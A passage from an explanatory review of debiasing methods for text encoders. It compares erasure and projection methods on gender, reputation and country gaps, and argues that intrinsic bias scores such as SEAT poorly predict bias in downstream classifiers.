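| MABEL | 84.9% | 0.60 points | 13.2 points |

Sentence-Debias changed neither measure of bias. FairFil reduced the overall difference in accuracy by more than a third, but the gap across occupations barely moved. Most of the bias in this task consists of gaps that favour men in some occupations and women in others, and the overall figure largely hides them. (He and colleagues had to write their own version of FairFil because no code was available, so its results may not match the original method's.)

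Sentence-Debias did slightly better on two other tasks. On WinoBias, the coreference test, the performance gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it fell from 32.8 to 31.0 points for one type of sentence and from 12.5 to 11.4 for the other. In the second task, Bias-NLI, the model must judge how a sentence such as "The nurse ate a bagel" relates to "The woman ate a bagel". The right answer is "neutral", since the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The share of neutral answers rose from 87.9% to 91.1%, but the model's average probability for "neutral" fell slightly, from 0.799 to 0.793.

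### Erasure on Stack Exchange in 2026

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. They used frozen embeddings from BERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral to predict whether users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find another user's answer helpful. They compared true positive rates between groups of answerers, such as those with high and low reputation.

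They started with an existing method called SAL, which finds and deletes the directions in which the embeddings vary most strongly with the group labels. This removes the differences between the groups' averages, as Mean Projection does. Their own version, H-SAL, replaces the labels with embeddings of the answerers' self-descriptions, which may mention a home town or a job, and deletes 50 directions. After applying either method, the researchers trained a linear classifier.

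The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Attribute and site | Before | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, StackOverflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Reputation, SuperUser | 8.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Reputation, English | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
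| Country, SuperUser | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

Both methods at least halve every reputation gap and narrow most of the country gaps. Deleting 50 random directions changes the reputation gaps by less than a point, so the improvement comes from choosing the right directions. SAL lowers accuracy on these tasks by at most 1.3 points, and H-SAL lowers it by between 0.7 and 3.9. This is good evidence that linear erasure can reduce unequal results in a task, at least when the encoder stays frozen.

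The gender results are much weaker. Noise is a more likely explanation than the weak initial signal Shao and colleagues suggest, since the gender gap on SuperUser is the second-largest they measured. They inferred gender from display names, which left only 188 test examples for each gender on SuperUser, and the classifier's accuracy in the gender experiments was only about 52% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A change from 11.6 to 10.4 means little under those conditions. The experiment therefore shows that erasure can work for some attributes, but it is a weak test of whether erasure works for gender.

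### Do intrinsic scores predict bias in a task?

SEAT would be a useful shortcut if encoders with lower scores also gave fairer results. To check this, Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on BiasInBios: the smaller and larger BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They correlated the gap in true positive rates with several intrinsic scores.

The gap correlated strongly with some scores, including the version of SEAT that uses each word's own vector, and less with CrowS-Pairs. Most of the correlations were negative, which Delobelle and colleagues say they expected because a larger gap means more bias. That would make sense only for intrinsic scores that fall as bias rises. A higher SEAT score also means more bias, so a negative correlation would mean that models with more measured bias in their vectors treated men and women more equally.

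Five models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, which is compatible with either a very strong relationship or none. Testing many scores also makes it likely that a few will correlate strongly by chance. And the five models differ in size, training text and language, so a correlation across them wouldn't establish that lowering one model's score makes that model fairer.

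Debiasing experiments test this more directly, because they change a given model's score and measure the effect on its results. In Tokpo and colleagues' experiment, Context-Debias lowered BERT's SEAT score by 84% without narrowing the gap on BiasInBios. Sentence-Debias left the SEAT score unchanged but made predictions far less sensitive to swapped gender, which was the only clear improvement on the task.

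CrowS-Pairs scores were no better at predicting bias in the task. Sentence-Debias brought BERT's score much closer to the ideal of 50% in Meade and colleagues' tests, but it didn't change the gap across occupations in He and colleagues' experiments. Context-Debias moved the score slightly further from 50%, from 57.25% to 58.01%, but narrowed the gap a little.

Earlier studies mostly agree. He and colleagues cite a finding by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that intrinsic and extrinsic measures don't correlate reliably. Steed and colleagues concluded in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) that bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning contributes little to bias in text classification afterwards. Tokpo and colleagues object to that study's use of the probabilities of gendered words to measure bias after Sentence-Debias. They argue that the projection lowers this score by altering the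 gendered words themselves, whether or not the stereotyped words have changed.

However, a 2021 study by Jin and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, suggests that the effects of debiasing an encoder can carry over to later tasks. MABEL's results are a modest example, since it improved both BERT's CrowS-Pairs score and its BiasInBios gap. Orgad and colleagues' probe also distinguished between their models better than an association test did. Some intrinsic measures may therefore be informative, but a lower SEAT score by itself is not a reason to expect a fairer classifier.
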